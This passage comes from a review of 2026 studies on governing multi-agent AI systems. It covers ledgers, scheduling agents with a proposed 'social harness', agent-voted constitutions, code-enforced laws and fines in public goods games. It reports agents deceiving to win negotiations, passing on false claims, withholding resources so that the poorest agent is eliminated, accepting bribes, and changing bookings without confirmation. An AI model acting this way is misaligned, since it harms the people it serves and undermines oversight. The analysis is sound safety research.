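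The scenario limited how useful beliefs could be, because the saboteurs always struck unseen. A belief helps the tribunal most when it comes from an eyewitness, and none of the 253 runs had one. Marsden and colleagues therefore ran a further test that gave one miner a true first-hand belief about who had cut the supports. The tribunal used this testimony to name the right saboteur in 16 of 107 cases and never named the wrong person because of it. Where no marks were readable, false accusations fell from 65 to 55.

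That still leaves 55 innocent people blamed. A better design might admit eyewitness testimony and exclude the weaker beliefs that produce false accusations when there is no witness, but the experiments did not test this combination. They also inserted the witness's knowledge directly, so they don't show how often inhabitants would ordinarily see a crime.

### What the guarantees rest on

Marsden and colleagues accept that they designed the five properties, so a sceptic could say that the ledger refused invalid acts because it was built to. They reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent, and engineers still have to test whether they do under load. They place their work in the tradition of electronic institutions such as AMELI, whose developers also kept enforcement independent of the agents' internals but relied on the design to guarantee enforcement.

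The reply works for the properties that were tested. The restarts created real chances for duplicate work, and the ledger received thousands of invalid attempts. The reply fails for the fifth property because all 2,581 completion claims were true, so the check on false claims never had to reject one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that the property "held". They could have scripted a false claim, just as they scripted the false report about the ore.

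The test of refusals was also narrow for 5,455 attempts, because all of them concerned the same imaginary lot of ore. Repeating one invalid request nine hundred times mostly retests the same check. None of the inhabitants had a goal that rewarded getting round the institution, and Marsden and colleagues say they did not test a capable agent looking for a way past it. They also did not change the inhabitants and the institution at the same time. A language model might have compensated for the tribunal's missing readings or exploited them.

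The ledger can also check a claim against the true state of the world, because that state is data in the simulation. Few real institutions can do this. A café's payment system can confirm that money left the account, but someone has to report whether the coffee arrived. For such claims, a real institution, like the tribunal, can guarantee only what its evidence supports.

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), language-model agents had to decide how to route delegated tasks while the experimenters gradually made one of the permitted routes less attractive. Without governance, violations rose from 0% to 20.8%. A code guard that made only local checks let through violations in 22 of 384 episodes, while one that checked provenance let through none. A constitution in the prompt also had no violations in 384 episodes, a much better result than the prompt-only constitution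 achieved in the Cournot market. This does not prove that prompts work better than code, because the constitution and the local guard also differed in how much the agents learned about the policy. But the local guard's results show that agents can still break a rule enforced in code if the code checks the wrong facts.

Someone also has to run the ledger, and in Copperhollow a single trusted institution does. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined what happens when the operator cheats. In their simulated town, agents running on Grok models could punch, intimidate and steal from one another or set fire to buildings. When the software was set to block every crime, it refused all 341 attempts across 18 runs. Punishment after the fact worked less well. In one study, an agent whose prompt encouraged it to offend received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried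 on as before.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town. An honest host prevented all crime. A dishonest host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld 55 false reports against innocent agents. When the organisations instead used a shared record, in which each checks every entry for itself, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who also designed the technology behind the record, note that their agents had no means of attacking it.

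Any such barrier is only as sound as its software. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

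### Rules that leave the choice to the agents

Many rules change what agents stand to gain or lose without blocking any action. Chen (2026) studied such rules in *Institutional Red-Teaming* by changing only one rule while keeping the agents and the task the same. Three agents share 12 units of resources, divided equally or unequally, and have up to three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. The rule under test determines who is eliminated if they fall short before the last round. If they are still short after the last round, all the remaining agents are eliminated. Elimination stands in for consequences such as throttling or shutting down an agent.

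Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, covering 228 combinations of target and starting resources. For each model, the choice of rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by between 22 and 58 percentage points. Three of the models show how much the best rule varied:

| Who is eliminated after an early failure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | 23% | 0% |
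| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule should give a rich agent a reason to cover the shortfall to avoid being eliminated. But agents in some of the other groups tried to avoid being the richest, and eliminating the richest agent took away resources the group needed.

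Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the other two can still reach the target with their 11 units. One GPT-4.1 Mini agent facing a similar choice wrote that it would contribute nothing so that the poorest participant "is eliminated".

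Every move in this game is valid, so a ledger like Copperhollow's would accept them all. The ledger's guarantees can hold for any model because they cover only what the institution accepts. Which permitted moves agents choose depends on the model, so a rule that works through incentives, such as the fines in the Cournot market, has to be tested with the models it will govern.

Chen also tested whether the wording of a rule matters. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when a sentence in the prompt named the poorest as the one who would bear the loss. When Chen deleted that sentence and left the rule unchanged, the figure fell to 22%. Chen attributes the difference to naming a target. But without the sentence, the agents also could not know that withholding their resources would put the poorest at risk, so the experiment does not separate the effect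 of naming a target from the effect of knowing how the rule worked.

Hiding the rule gave less protection when the game lasted three rounds, because the agents could see who was eliminated and often worked out the rule. A poorest agent was eliminated in 65% of games, compared with 87% when the prompt named the target. Chen's game is deliberately simple, with no communication between agents and no penalty other than elimination. Its figures may not carry over to other settings. Chen therefore recommends approving a rule only for a particular model and deployment, and repeating the tests whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes.

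## Agents of different owners scheduling meetings

Chen's agents could not send each other messages, and every act in Copperhollow passed through a single institution. Personal agents that arrange things for different people write to each other in ordinary language, usually with no institution between them. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents schedule meetings. The agents often failed even when all were honest. Chugh and colleagues propose five layers of software and rules to deal with these failures, but have not built or tested the full set.

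### Why separate principals matter

When a team of agents has one owner, the owner can settle any disagreement. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed coordination protocol, calls a session multi-principal if at least two independent principals have agents in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In such a session, no principal can settle a conflict alone. The agents cannot assume that the others are truthful or follow the same policies, and each principal needs a way to verify afterwards who decided what.

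In scheduling, a student's agent lacks information about which of a professor's appointments could move, and the professor may not want to share it. The student and professor both want to meet but may prefer different times. Chugh and colleagues point out that a single agent with all the calendars could solve their tasks. But everyone would have to trust that agent with private information, and it would have to weigh their competing wishes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and violated privacy more often as the interactions went on.

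### Two scheduling tasks

In the first task, students each ask for a 30-minute meeting with Prof. Alvarez, whose calendar also has time set aside for writing grants and revising papers. In the second, Alvarez has to find one 30-minute slot to meet with teaching assistants, whose classes leave few times when everyone is free. Each person has an agent that manages their calendar and runs on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents. The prompts described the agents' goals and tools but not how to conduct the conversation.

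Chugh and colleagues tested groups of one, three, five and seven students or assistants. Either every agent used GPT-5.4, or one agent, typically the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest used GPT-5.4. They ran each combination ten times. A run succeeded only if all the agents agreed on the meeting times and kept every earlier commitment.

The researchers also varied how the agents communicated. With separate conversations, an agent's model saw only one exchange at a time, so while replying to one assistant it was unaware of what another had written. With a shared session, it saw all of its own conversations together. For the staff meeting, they also tried a group chat that delivered every message to everyone in the same order. The results with five assistants show the differences:

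| Staff meeting, five assistants | Success, all GPT-5.4 | Success, one Opus 4.8 | Messages, all GPT-5.4 | Messages, one Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 30% | 0% | 242 | 126 |
| Shared session | 50% | 90% | 237 | 204 |
| Group chat | 60% | 80% | 10 | 46 |

### Why honest agents failed

Some failures only wasted messages. With one student and separate conversations, the GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in every run but exchanged 162 messages on average, when a few would have been enough. After booking, they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks. They also often sent each other their internal reasoning, which prompted further replies.

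With more students, the professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order that requests arrived. If the first student could come on Monday or Tuesday and got Monday, and the second could come only on Monday, the agent typically rejected the second request instead of moving the first student to Tuesday. With five students and separate conversations, only 60% of runs succeeded in either configuration.

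For the staff meeting, the GPT-5.4 professor tended to propose a time straight away. This worked when everybody was free, but otherwise the agents often failed to find an alternative. The Opus professor was more likely to ask about everyone's availability first. This is a better plan, but the model could not combine answers from separate conversations. All 30 Opus runs with three or more assistants failed. In some, the agents kept exchanging messages without agreeing on a time, and in others the assistants ended up with different times for the same meeting.

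The shared session largely fixed this. With seven assistants, the success rate of groups with an Opus professor rose from 0% to 90%. With nine successes in only ten runs, the true rate could be as low as 55%, but chance does not plausibly explain such a large increase. It could easily explain smaller differences, such as 50% versus 60% in the table. The shared session also caused new problems in the students' task. The Opus professor sent students updates about meetings they had no part in, which is a privacy risk, and some students' agents altered an existing meeting with an adviser because they mistook it for the one with Alvarez.

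Group chat cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 when all agents used GPT-5.4, and by a factor of 3 to 10 with an Opus professor. It did not reliably improve success, and groups with an Opus professor tended to do somewhat worse in group chat than in a shared session. All agents received messages in the same order, but they began writing before they had seen the latest one, so their replies crossed. In an example from Chugh and colleagues, Alice proposes Tuesday, Bob accepts, and Cara asks for Wednesday. Bob switches to Wednesday for Cara. Alice then announces Wednesday just as Cara changes her mind, and the discussion starts again.

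Agents may do better when the software structures the conversation. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars and a series of meetings to book, each with three participants. Each round had a phase for talking and a phase in which participants independently submitted their decisions, which the software then checked. Depending on the model and task, agents booked 77% to 93% of their meetings and sent three to four messages per booking. Chugh and colleagues used different models and tasks, so comparing the two studies can only suggest that the structure helped.

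Zou and colleagues also tested simple programs without language models. In one, every participant tells the organiser how inconvenient each slot would be, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total inconvenience. This program booked every meeting with about two messages per participant, but it requires people to reveal a lot about their calendars. The most private program booked fewer than half the meetings. All these results assume that agents report their availability truthfully.

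### What one dishonest agent could do

Chugh and colleagues dropped this assumption and made one agent faulty. In the staff meeting, it replied promptly but always gave an excuse for why its principal could not attend. With three assistants in a group chat, success fell from 90% to 0% when all agents used GPT-5.4, and to 30% when the professor's agent used Opus. Often the professor's agent booked a meeting with the others and then cancelled it after the faulty agent objected, or left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide.

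This may not always have been a mistake. The task instructions did not specify how many assistants had to attend or who could postpone, and a human secretary might also have waited. In the better runs, agents booked a time within the week and let the professor decide whether to postpone.

In the students' task, threats and pleas for accommodation sometimes led the professor's agent to give up all or part of an earlier commitment. False statements were much more effective. When an agent falsely claimed that someone had cancelled a commitment, the other agent acted on the claim in every run that used only GPT-5.4 and in 20% to 30% of runs that included Opus. The Opus figures may be too low, because the researchers had refined the attack by testing it on GPT-5.4. The models refused direct requests to lie, but a dishonest principal could tell an agent something false, and the agent would pass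 it on as fact.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that deception was the most effective tactic when two agents negotiated a meeting slot for their users. Agents reliably got their preferred slot when prompted to deceive. Persuasion and threats brought little overall gain, because more negotiations ended without a deal.

Several agents can also cause harm together through requests that each look reasonable. When students' agents each asked about a different day, the professor's agent disclosed the professor's availability and named commitments in every run. Combined, the answers could reveal the professor's whole week, and the professor's agent had no way to detect that the students were pooling them.

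### The five layers

Chugh and colleagues call their proposal a social harness. Unlike an agent's ordinary, or personal, harness, it manages the agent's dealings with other agents.

| Layer | What it provides | Failures it addresses | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature that ties each message to an agent and its principal | Impersonation | Prevents |
| Ordered communication | Group messages with fixed turns | Crossing replies, split bookings | Prevents |
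| Personal firewall | Checks on messages before the agent acts on them | False claims, threats | Detects |
| Shared norms | Rules on who may write, about what, and when to stop | Endless acknowledgments, stalling | Detects |
| Institutions | Records, adjudication and sanctions | Collusion, and lies that come to light later | Investigates |

The experiments did not test impersonation, but *Agents of Chaos*, an earlier study of OpenClaw agents, had demonstrated it. Norms count as detection because they take effect when a firewall checks messages against them.

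Suppose Alvarez's agent has to arrange a meeting with five assistants. The group first needs norms, which configure the layers below. For valuable tasks, Chugh and colleagues want these norms in a "contract", a formal protocol that designers can analyse in advance, for example to check that no one can stall the process forever. The contract might specify that four assistants are enough, that only the professor can postpone, and that the conversation ends once the booking is confirmed.

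Alvarez's agent then signs its request, and each assistant's software verifies that the message comes from this agent and that the agent acts for Alvarez. The communication layer performs a "gather", which collects one reply from each assistant. Alvarez's agent chooses a time, and a "multicast" sends it to the whole group. Ordering messages after agents have written them would be too late, because an agent may already have changed its calendar while composing a reply. For actions that cannot be undone, Chugh and colleagues suggest that the software call a model only after the group has agreed whose turn it is. The software also has to guarantee every agent a turn eventually, or a malicious agent could keep the others waiting indefinitely.

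One assistant's agent replies that the dean has cancelled Tuesday's lunch with Alvarez, so Tuesday noon is free. Alvarez's firewall first checks that the reply has the right form. A language model then reads the reply in isolation from the main agent and judges that an assistant lacks the authority to announce the cancellation, so the firewall rejects the claim and the lunch stays in the calendar. Another assistant's agent asks to move the meeting to next week. Under the contract only the professor can postpone, and the other four assistants can attend, so the meeting goes ahead.

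If the firewall had let the false claim through, Alvarez could later take the signed messages to an institution, which might bar the sender's agent from scheduling with anyone in the department for a month. The other members' firewalls would apply the ban.

### Identity and signed records

That ban works only if the institution can establish who sent the message and the sender can't return under a new name. The firms in the Cournot market couldn't do this, so suspension always removed them from the market. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a central registry that enrols developers, issues signed identity cards to agents and can revoke them. But revocation has little effect if a new card is easy to get. The identity has to be tied to a person or organisation that would lose a lot by starting again.

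Linking an agent to its principal also matters because the agent may repeat a lie without any sign that it is false. A signed record can prove that the assistant's agent announced the cancellation, but not whether the assistant invented it or misunderstood the dean, so an institution would still have to investigate.

A record is also more useful if people can check it without trusting whoever runs the messaging service. *CoordX Types* (2026) contrasts CoordX with LLM-X, an exchange for personal agents. In LLM-X, a gateway checks the sender's access token when a message arrives, but its description includes no signature on the message itself. If a dispute arises later, the parties have to rely on the gateway's account. In CoordX, the sender signs every entry, and each party can verify the signature from its own copy. This matters when the operator cheats, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues' dishonest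 host did.

Signatures offer little protection against the students who pool their answers, because each request comes from a genuine student. To see the pattern, an investigator would have to compare several students' records, which contain private conversations. Someone therefore has to decide when an investigator may read them, or the institution itself becomes a threat to the students' privacy.

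### Evidence for the layers

The experiments provide the most evidence about ordered communication. The group chat, a partial version of it, sharply reduced the number of messages but did not reliably reduce the number of failures. The largest gain in success came from the shared session, which none of the five layers provides. Chugh and colleagues acknowledge that agents also have to get better at handling several conversations internally, and that the boundary between the personal and the social harness is unsettled.

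A larger study supports the case for firewalls. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals on tasks such as legal work and contract negotiations. The agents went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim only when the protocol forced them to. In Chugh and colleagues' runs, the professor's agent sometimes demanded verification before it would change an appointment, but demanding proof is easier than checking a source.

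Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that replacing the messaging protocol with a simple relay did not systematically change outcomes. They recommend adding structured information to messages, such as the source of a claim. Agents that detect a problem also need the authority to stop it. In one of their software tasks, a security agent flagged a malicious package and sent a message to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped the package anyway.

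Nobody appears to have tested all five layers together, but two later studies tested something close to the contracts. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) built software that enforces a conversation protocol on an airline's customer-service agent. The airline requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but simulated customers told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". When the rule was only in its prompt, the agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks using GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs using Claude Haiku 5.5. It made none when the software withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer said yes.

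This is regimentation, and it did not significantly reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The zero follows from the design, though, because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". That test would also accept "yes, but not that one". How often the prompt failed is more informative. In one set of runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes received full marks on the benchmark because the bookings ended up as expected. The experiment had only one agent and one customer, so it can't show whether a contract would keep a group of agents from stalling.

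Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, studied agreements between companies. When a road closure delays a delivery, for example, the companies' agents may agree on a new date but overlook the payment that depends on it. In Wang and colleagues' system, a ledger lists every outstanding obligation, and an amendment takes effect only if it deals with all of them and each company has approved its exact content. On cases chosen to test this safeguard, 74% of outcomes were correct with it and 32% without it. Another comparison had the opposite result, and they could not establish why. The study therefore supports this specific safeguard more than it supports contracts in general.

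The layers' effect on speed is also unknown. Fixed turns make agents wait, and a firewall that uses a language model delays every message. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a similar firewall, does not model this delay either. For a small meeting, the layers might save time overall. If each of five assistants needs one request, one reply and one announcement, there are 15 messages to check, while the agents with separate conversations or a shared session exchanged well over 100. Agents in larger groups would wait longer for their turns, and Chugh and colleagues want to find out when agents can safely write at the same time because their actions are reversible.

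They also leave open who sets the policies. They compare their software to an executive, which can apply rules but needs a legislature to make them and a judiciary to settle disputes. Even the contract for a staff meeting sets a policy. A quorum of four keeps one assistant from blocking the meeting, but it also lets the professor schedule it during somebody's class. When the agents had no group chat, they always left the organising to the professor's agent, although the assistants' agents could have written to one another. If the professor's agent also drafts the contract, the assistants may get a quorum they never agreed to.

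## Agents that write, vote on and enforce their own rules

If the professor's agent shouldn't draft the contract for a staff meeting alone, the agents could write it together. They have information about their situation, and they can change a rule that stops working. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) tested this idea by comparing rules that agents voted on with rules that an outside search found for them. The outside rules did better in two of three environments, but in one of those two they came last after the researchers changed the payoffs.

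### Voted rules and searched rules

Each simulation has six agents in two teams of three, all running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In a gridworld, agents gather materials for building projects and can attack or rob each other. In a trading game, they barter for the goods they need. The third environment is a public goods game, a standard test of whether people cooperate when each would gain by leaving the work to others.

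In every round of the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a number m and divides it equally among the remaining players. With six players and m = 1.5, a contributed token returns 0.25 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.75 but the group gains 0.5. If everyone contributes 10, each player gets 15. If one player keeps everything while the other five contribute 10, that player gets 22.5 and the others get 12.5 each. Players can also spend up to 3 tokens a round to punish someone, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, an overseer program eliminates the poorest player, so two of the six remain after 40 rounds.

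Some groups had no rules. Others began with a blank constitution, and every ten rounds each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. Niranjani and colleagues call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate phase, so the agents voted on proposals without discussing them. For the remaining groups, a language model generated variants of a constitution, tested them in simulations and improved the high-scoring ones over 30 iterations. The agents played under the finished constitution and could not amend it. In every case, the rules were only text in the agents' prompts.

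The constitution found by search for the public goods game has three short rules: contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less in the previous round, and announce that you will contribute 10. The constitutions chosen by vote are much longer. One required each player to contribute between 1% and 10% of their wealth, and set up a fund to redistribute tokens to the poorest players when inequality passed a threshold.

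Half of the 180 runs compared the three approaches across the environments. On a "stability score", the searched rules beat the voted ones by 0.458 to 0.319 in the gridworld and by 0.472 to 0.376 in the public goods game. There was no significant difference in trading. The other 90 runs varied the multiplier in the public goods game but kept the constitution that the search had found at 1.5:

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules |
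|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At 0.75, every contributed token loses value, so the players do best if they all keep their tokens. The searched constitution still required them to contribute everything.

### What the stability score measures

The score is 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C, where P is productivity, V is the share of agents who survive and C is conflict. In the public goods game, V is always one third because the overseer eliminates four of the six players, and C is close to zero. Nearly all the differences in score therefore come from P, which is the players' average wealth divided by what a player would earn if everyone contributed fully every round. Eliminated players stop earning but evidently stay in the average, so full contribution gives a P of 0.75 and a score of 0.475.

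The benchmark for P falls with the multiplier. At 0.75, a player earns 7.5 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and keeps 10 if no one does. A group that contributes nothing would reach a P of 1 and a score of 0.6. The score therefore rewards agents for keeping their tokens, which is reasonable because it makes them richer. But agents without any rules also did this fairly well, and voting added only 0.023 to their score. The searched rules look stable across the table only because the benchmark fell along with players' earnings, which were about half as high at 0.75 as at 1.5.

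The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of who writes the rules from the effect of whether anyone can revise them. Niranjani and colleagues did not repeat the search at 0.75, where it might well have found a rule telling agents to contribute nothing. The voted rules were at a disadvantage too, because the agents played the first ten of 40 rounds before they could adopt any. The comparison also favours the search because they chose the searched constitution that scored best on the same ten random seeds they used for the main comparison. They suggest starting with searched rules and letting agents amend them, but did not test this combination.

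### Penalties that nobody carried out

Of the 30 groups that voted on rules, 29 adopted penalties, such as cutting an agent's share of resources by 5% or 10%. None adopted a rule telling agents to spend resources to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members, but the penalties that 29 groups adopted make this doubtful. Those penalties depended on an authority to apply them, and the simulation had none, so nobody enforced them.

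The missing rule has simpler explanations. The trading game has no action for punishing another player, so the ten of 30 groups that played it could hardly have adopted the rule. The model that ran the search was also told about the punishment action and the scoring formula, but neither appears in the template used to ask agents for amendments.

Punishment also may not be why the searched rules succeeded. The paper's appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and reports zero conflict in every run. If so, no agent applied the searched punishment rule, although the threat of punishment may still have helped.

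But the wealth figures suggest that some agents did punish. At a multiplier of 1.5, a group that contributed nothing and never punished would have a P of 0.50, and any contribution would raise it. Nine of the ten groups without rules fell below 0.50 in the multiplier experiment. Only punishment destroys wealth at this multiplier, so these agents probably punished each other often. Only one of the ten groups with voted rules fell below 0.50, and groups with searched rules came close to the maximum for full contribution. Punishment therefore seems to have been most common where no rule called for it. The searched rules may have worked mainly because "contribute 10" was a clear instruction, and when agents followed it there was nobody to punish.

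These prompt-only rules worked much better than the constitution in the Cournot market, perhaps because "Contribute 10" needs no interpretation, while the constitution left each firm to judge which quantities would count as collusion. The experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

### Laws written as programs

A vote has more effect if software carries out the result. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery and write their laws as Python functions.

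The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and can draw on savings if it catches less. An agent that runs out of savings leaves the game permanently. With abundant fish, the lake can supply 50 units a round without the stock shrinking, and the five agents need 35. Under what Rehm calls fatal scarcity, the capacity gradually falls until the lake can supply only 28, enough for four agents.

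After fishing, the agents discuss possible laws and may each propose one. A law can change catch limits, impose penalties, move money between accounts or remove a member. A sandbox runs each proposal on a copy of the game and returns any errors, which the proposer has two chances to fix. Voters then see a short summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the software runs the law in every later round, so its effect doesn't depend on whether agents choose to obey.

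Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models. A run succeeded if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. With abundant fish, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5% (21 runs) to 75.0% (30 runs). The evidence for this large difference is modest, with a p-value of 0.035 before correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made and 0.211 after. When the supply was just enough for five agents, the success rate was 5% with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, one run succeeded with laws and none without.

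The agents did propose removing members when there was too little fish. In 17% of all proposed laws, the preview named someone for removal, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed. Rehm sees the vote as the obstacle to survival. However, 91 of the 118 removal proposals made under fatal scarcity would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could still feed four, so voters may have had good reason to reject many of them.

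Rehm then took one law from an earlier run and changed what voters saw. When the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, 8.3% voted for the law. When the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no victim, 54.7% did. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval to 4.2% for the immediate version and 35.4% for the delayed one, still a large gap.

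A separate test used a simpler law that removed one named agent. Under fatal scarcity, 91% of agents approved their own removal when the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when the sentence was about self-interest. Whoever writes the prompt and designs the ballot can therefore have more influence than the voters. A majority vote in such a system is weak evidence that the agents would support the same law if someone presented it differently.

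Under fatal scarcity, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5% with either of two changes: letting models reason at length before proposing and voting, or giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start. All 11 successful communities in the reasoning condition removed at least one member, while ten of the 11 successful communities with a treasury kept all five members. Rehm's measure treats these outcomes as equal because it counts only starvation as a failure, but the difference matters for a layer that is supposed to produce acceptable outcomes.

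Replacing the majority vote with a single agent who could pass any valid law brought the success rate to 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The single lawmaker passed every proposal to remove someone, but passed fewer laws overall than the majority had.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, also combined a vote with software that carries out the result. Eighteen agents, told to care only about their own gain, barter for goods they cannot produce. A trading partner can take the goods and give nothing back. At the start, the agents propose and vote on how a neutral mediator should handle trades, and any agent can then ask the mediator to carry out a trade. This arrangement did best of the eight compared, which included reputation scores, binding contracts, costly sanctions and a controller modelled on the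 one in the Cournot market. The strongest attack Ng and Shen found lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse.

The vote may have contributed little to this success. The agents chose from a few options, such as completing a trade on the proposed terms or cancelling it, and no condition used a mediator designed by the researchers for comparison. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for mediation than for letting agents design it.

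### Punishment by peers

If no software carries out the rules, the agents have to enforce them. This creates a second dilemma, because punishing a free rider uses up the punisher's own resources while the whole group benefits. People often punish anyway. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites, for comparison, human experiments in which allowing punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20.

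Teo ran the same kind of game with six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can anonymously assign up to 10 punishment points to each of them. Each point takes one token from the punisher and three from the target.

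Final-round contributions were lower with punishment than without it at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In three of the six sizes, players who contributed more also received more punishment, which gives them a reason to contribute less. The largest model punished low contributors instead, but its groups also gained nothing from punishment. Human free riders sometimes punish cooperators in revenge. The Qwen agents showed no such pattern, since the punishment an agent received did not predict how much it gave out in the next round.

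These results need some caution. The models already contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the final round without punishment, so they had less room to improve than the people did. Teo also warns that the models' choice of targets changed with the wording of the sanction, and that the software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and even the largest version tested is small by current standards.

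In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents could decide whether to live under sanctions at all. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and in each round they chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. They had 20 tokens to contribute, and the game multiplied each group's pool by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. One token spent on a reward gave the recipient one, and one spent on punishment took away three. Some of the results, beside those from an earlier experiment with people, were:

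| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The most cooperative models matched people's contributions but almost never punished anyone. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing, while each punishment destroys four tokens. But the experiment doesn't show that rewards caused the cooperation, because Llama's agents might have contributed just as much with no way to reward each other.

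Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models trained to reason before answering cooperated less. Agents using o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, often explaining that this maximised their own payoff. But o3-mini's agents seldom contributed so little at its low reasoning setting and never did at medium, and two of the reasoning configurations were run only once. In Rehm's fishery, more reasoning helped communities survive. The finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore does not establish a general rule about reasoning, especially since all the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

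### An agent with the power to fine

A group can avoid the second dilemma by giving one agent the job of punishing. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tests this in 4,320 games with newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each game has five players and 15 rounds. One player is the leader throughout and can fine the others at no cost to itself. In many of the games, players can also offer the leader private payments.

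How much a fine must raise contributions to be worthwhile depends on r, the number by which the game multiplies contributions. The group's total earnings are its starting tokens plus (r − 1) times the contributions, minus all fines. Bribes don't change the total because they only move tokens between players. With the lowest multiplier in the experiment, 1.5, a contributed token adds only half a token to the group's earnings, so a one-token fine has to bring in two more tokens of contributions to break even. With the highest, 3.5, it has to bring in only 0.4.

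GPT-5.6 Luna leaders imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered them bribes, even when told to put the group's earnings first. In the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, players rarely offered bribes, but the leaders set fines so poorly that the fines used up much of the gain from cooperation. The institution in the Cournot market avoided bribery because a program with published rules decided the fines, and firms had no way to pay the program.

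Baltaji and Varshney also showed the players a record of everyone's past contributions, offers to the leader and fines, with mixed effects. When one player always contributed nothing and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publishing the record significantly reduced the group's earnings. Players could see that the free rider was going unpunished, but they couldn't remove the leader or appeal a decision. Without such a remedy, people may mainly learn from transparency that contributing is pointless, although the experiment does not establish that this is why earnings fell.

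### Teams with one owner

Agents can also fail to enforce a goal that they all share. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which a manager agent divides the work among eight coding agents. Each team has one owner, and no agent has anything to gain by breaking a rule. The study compared these teams with a single agent running on the same model.

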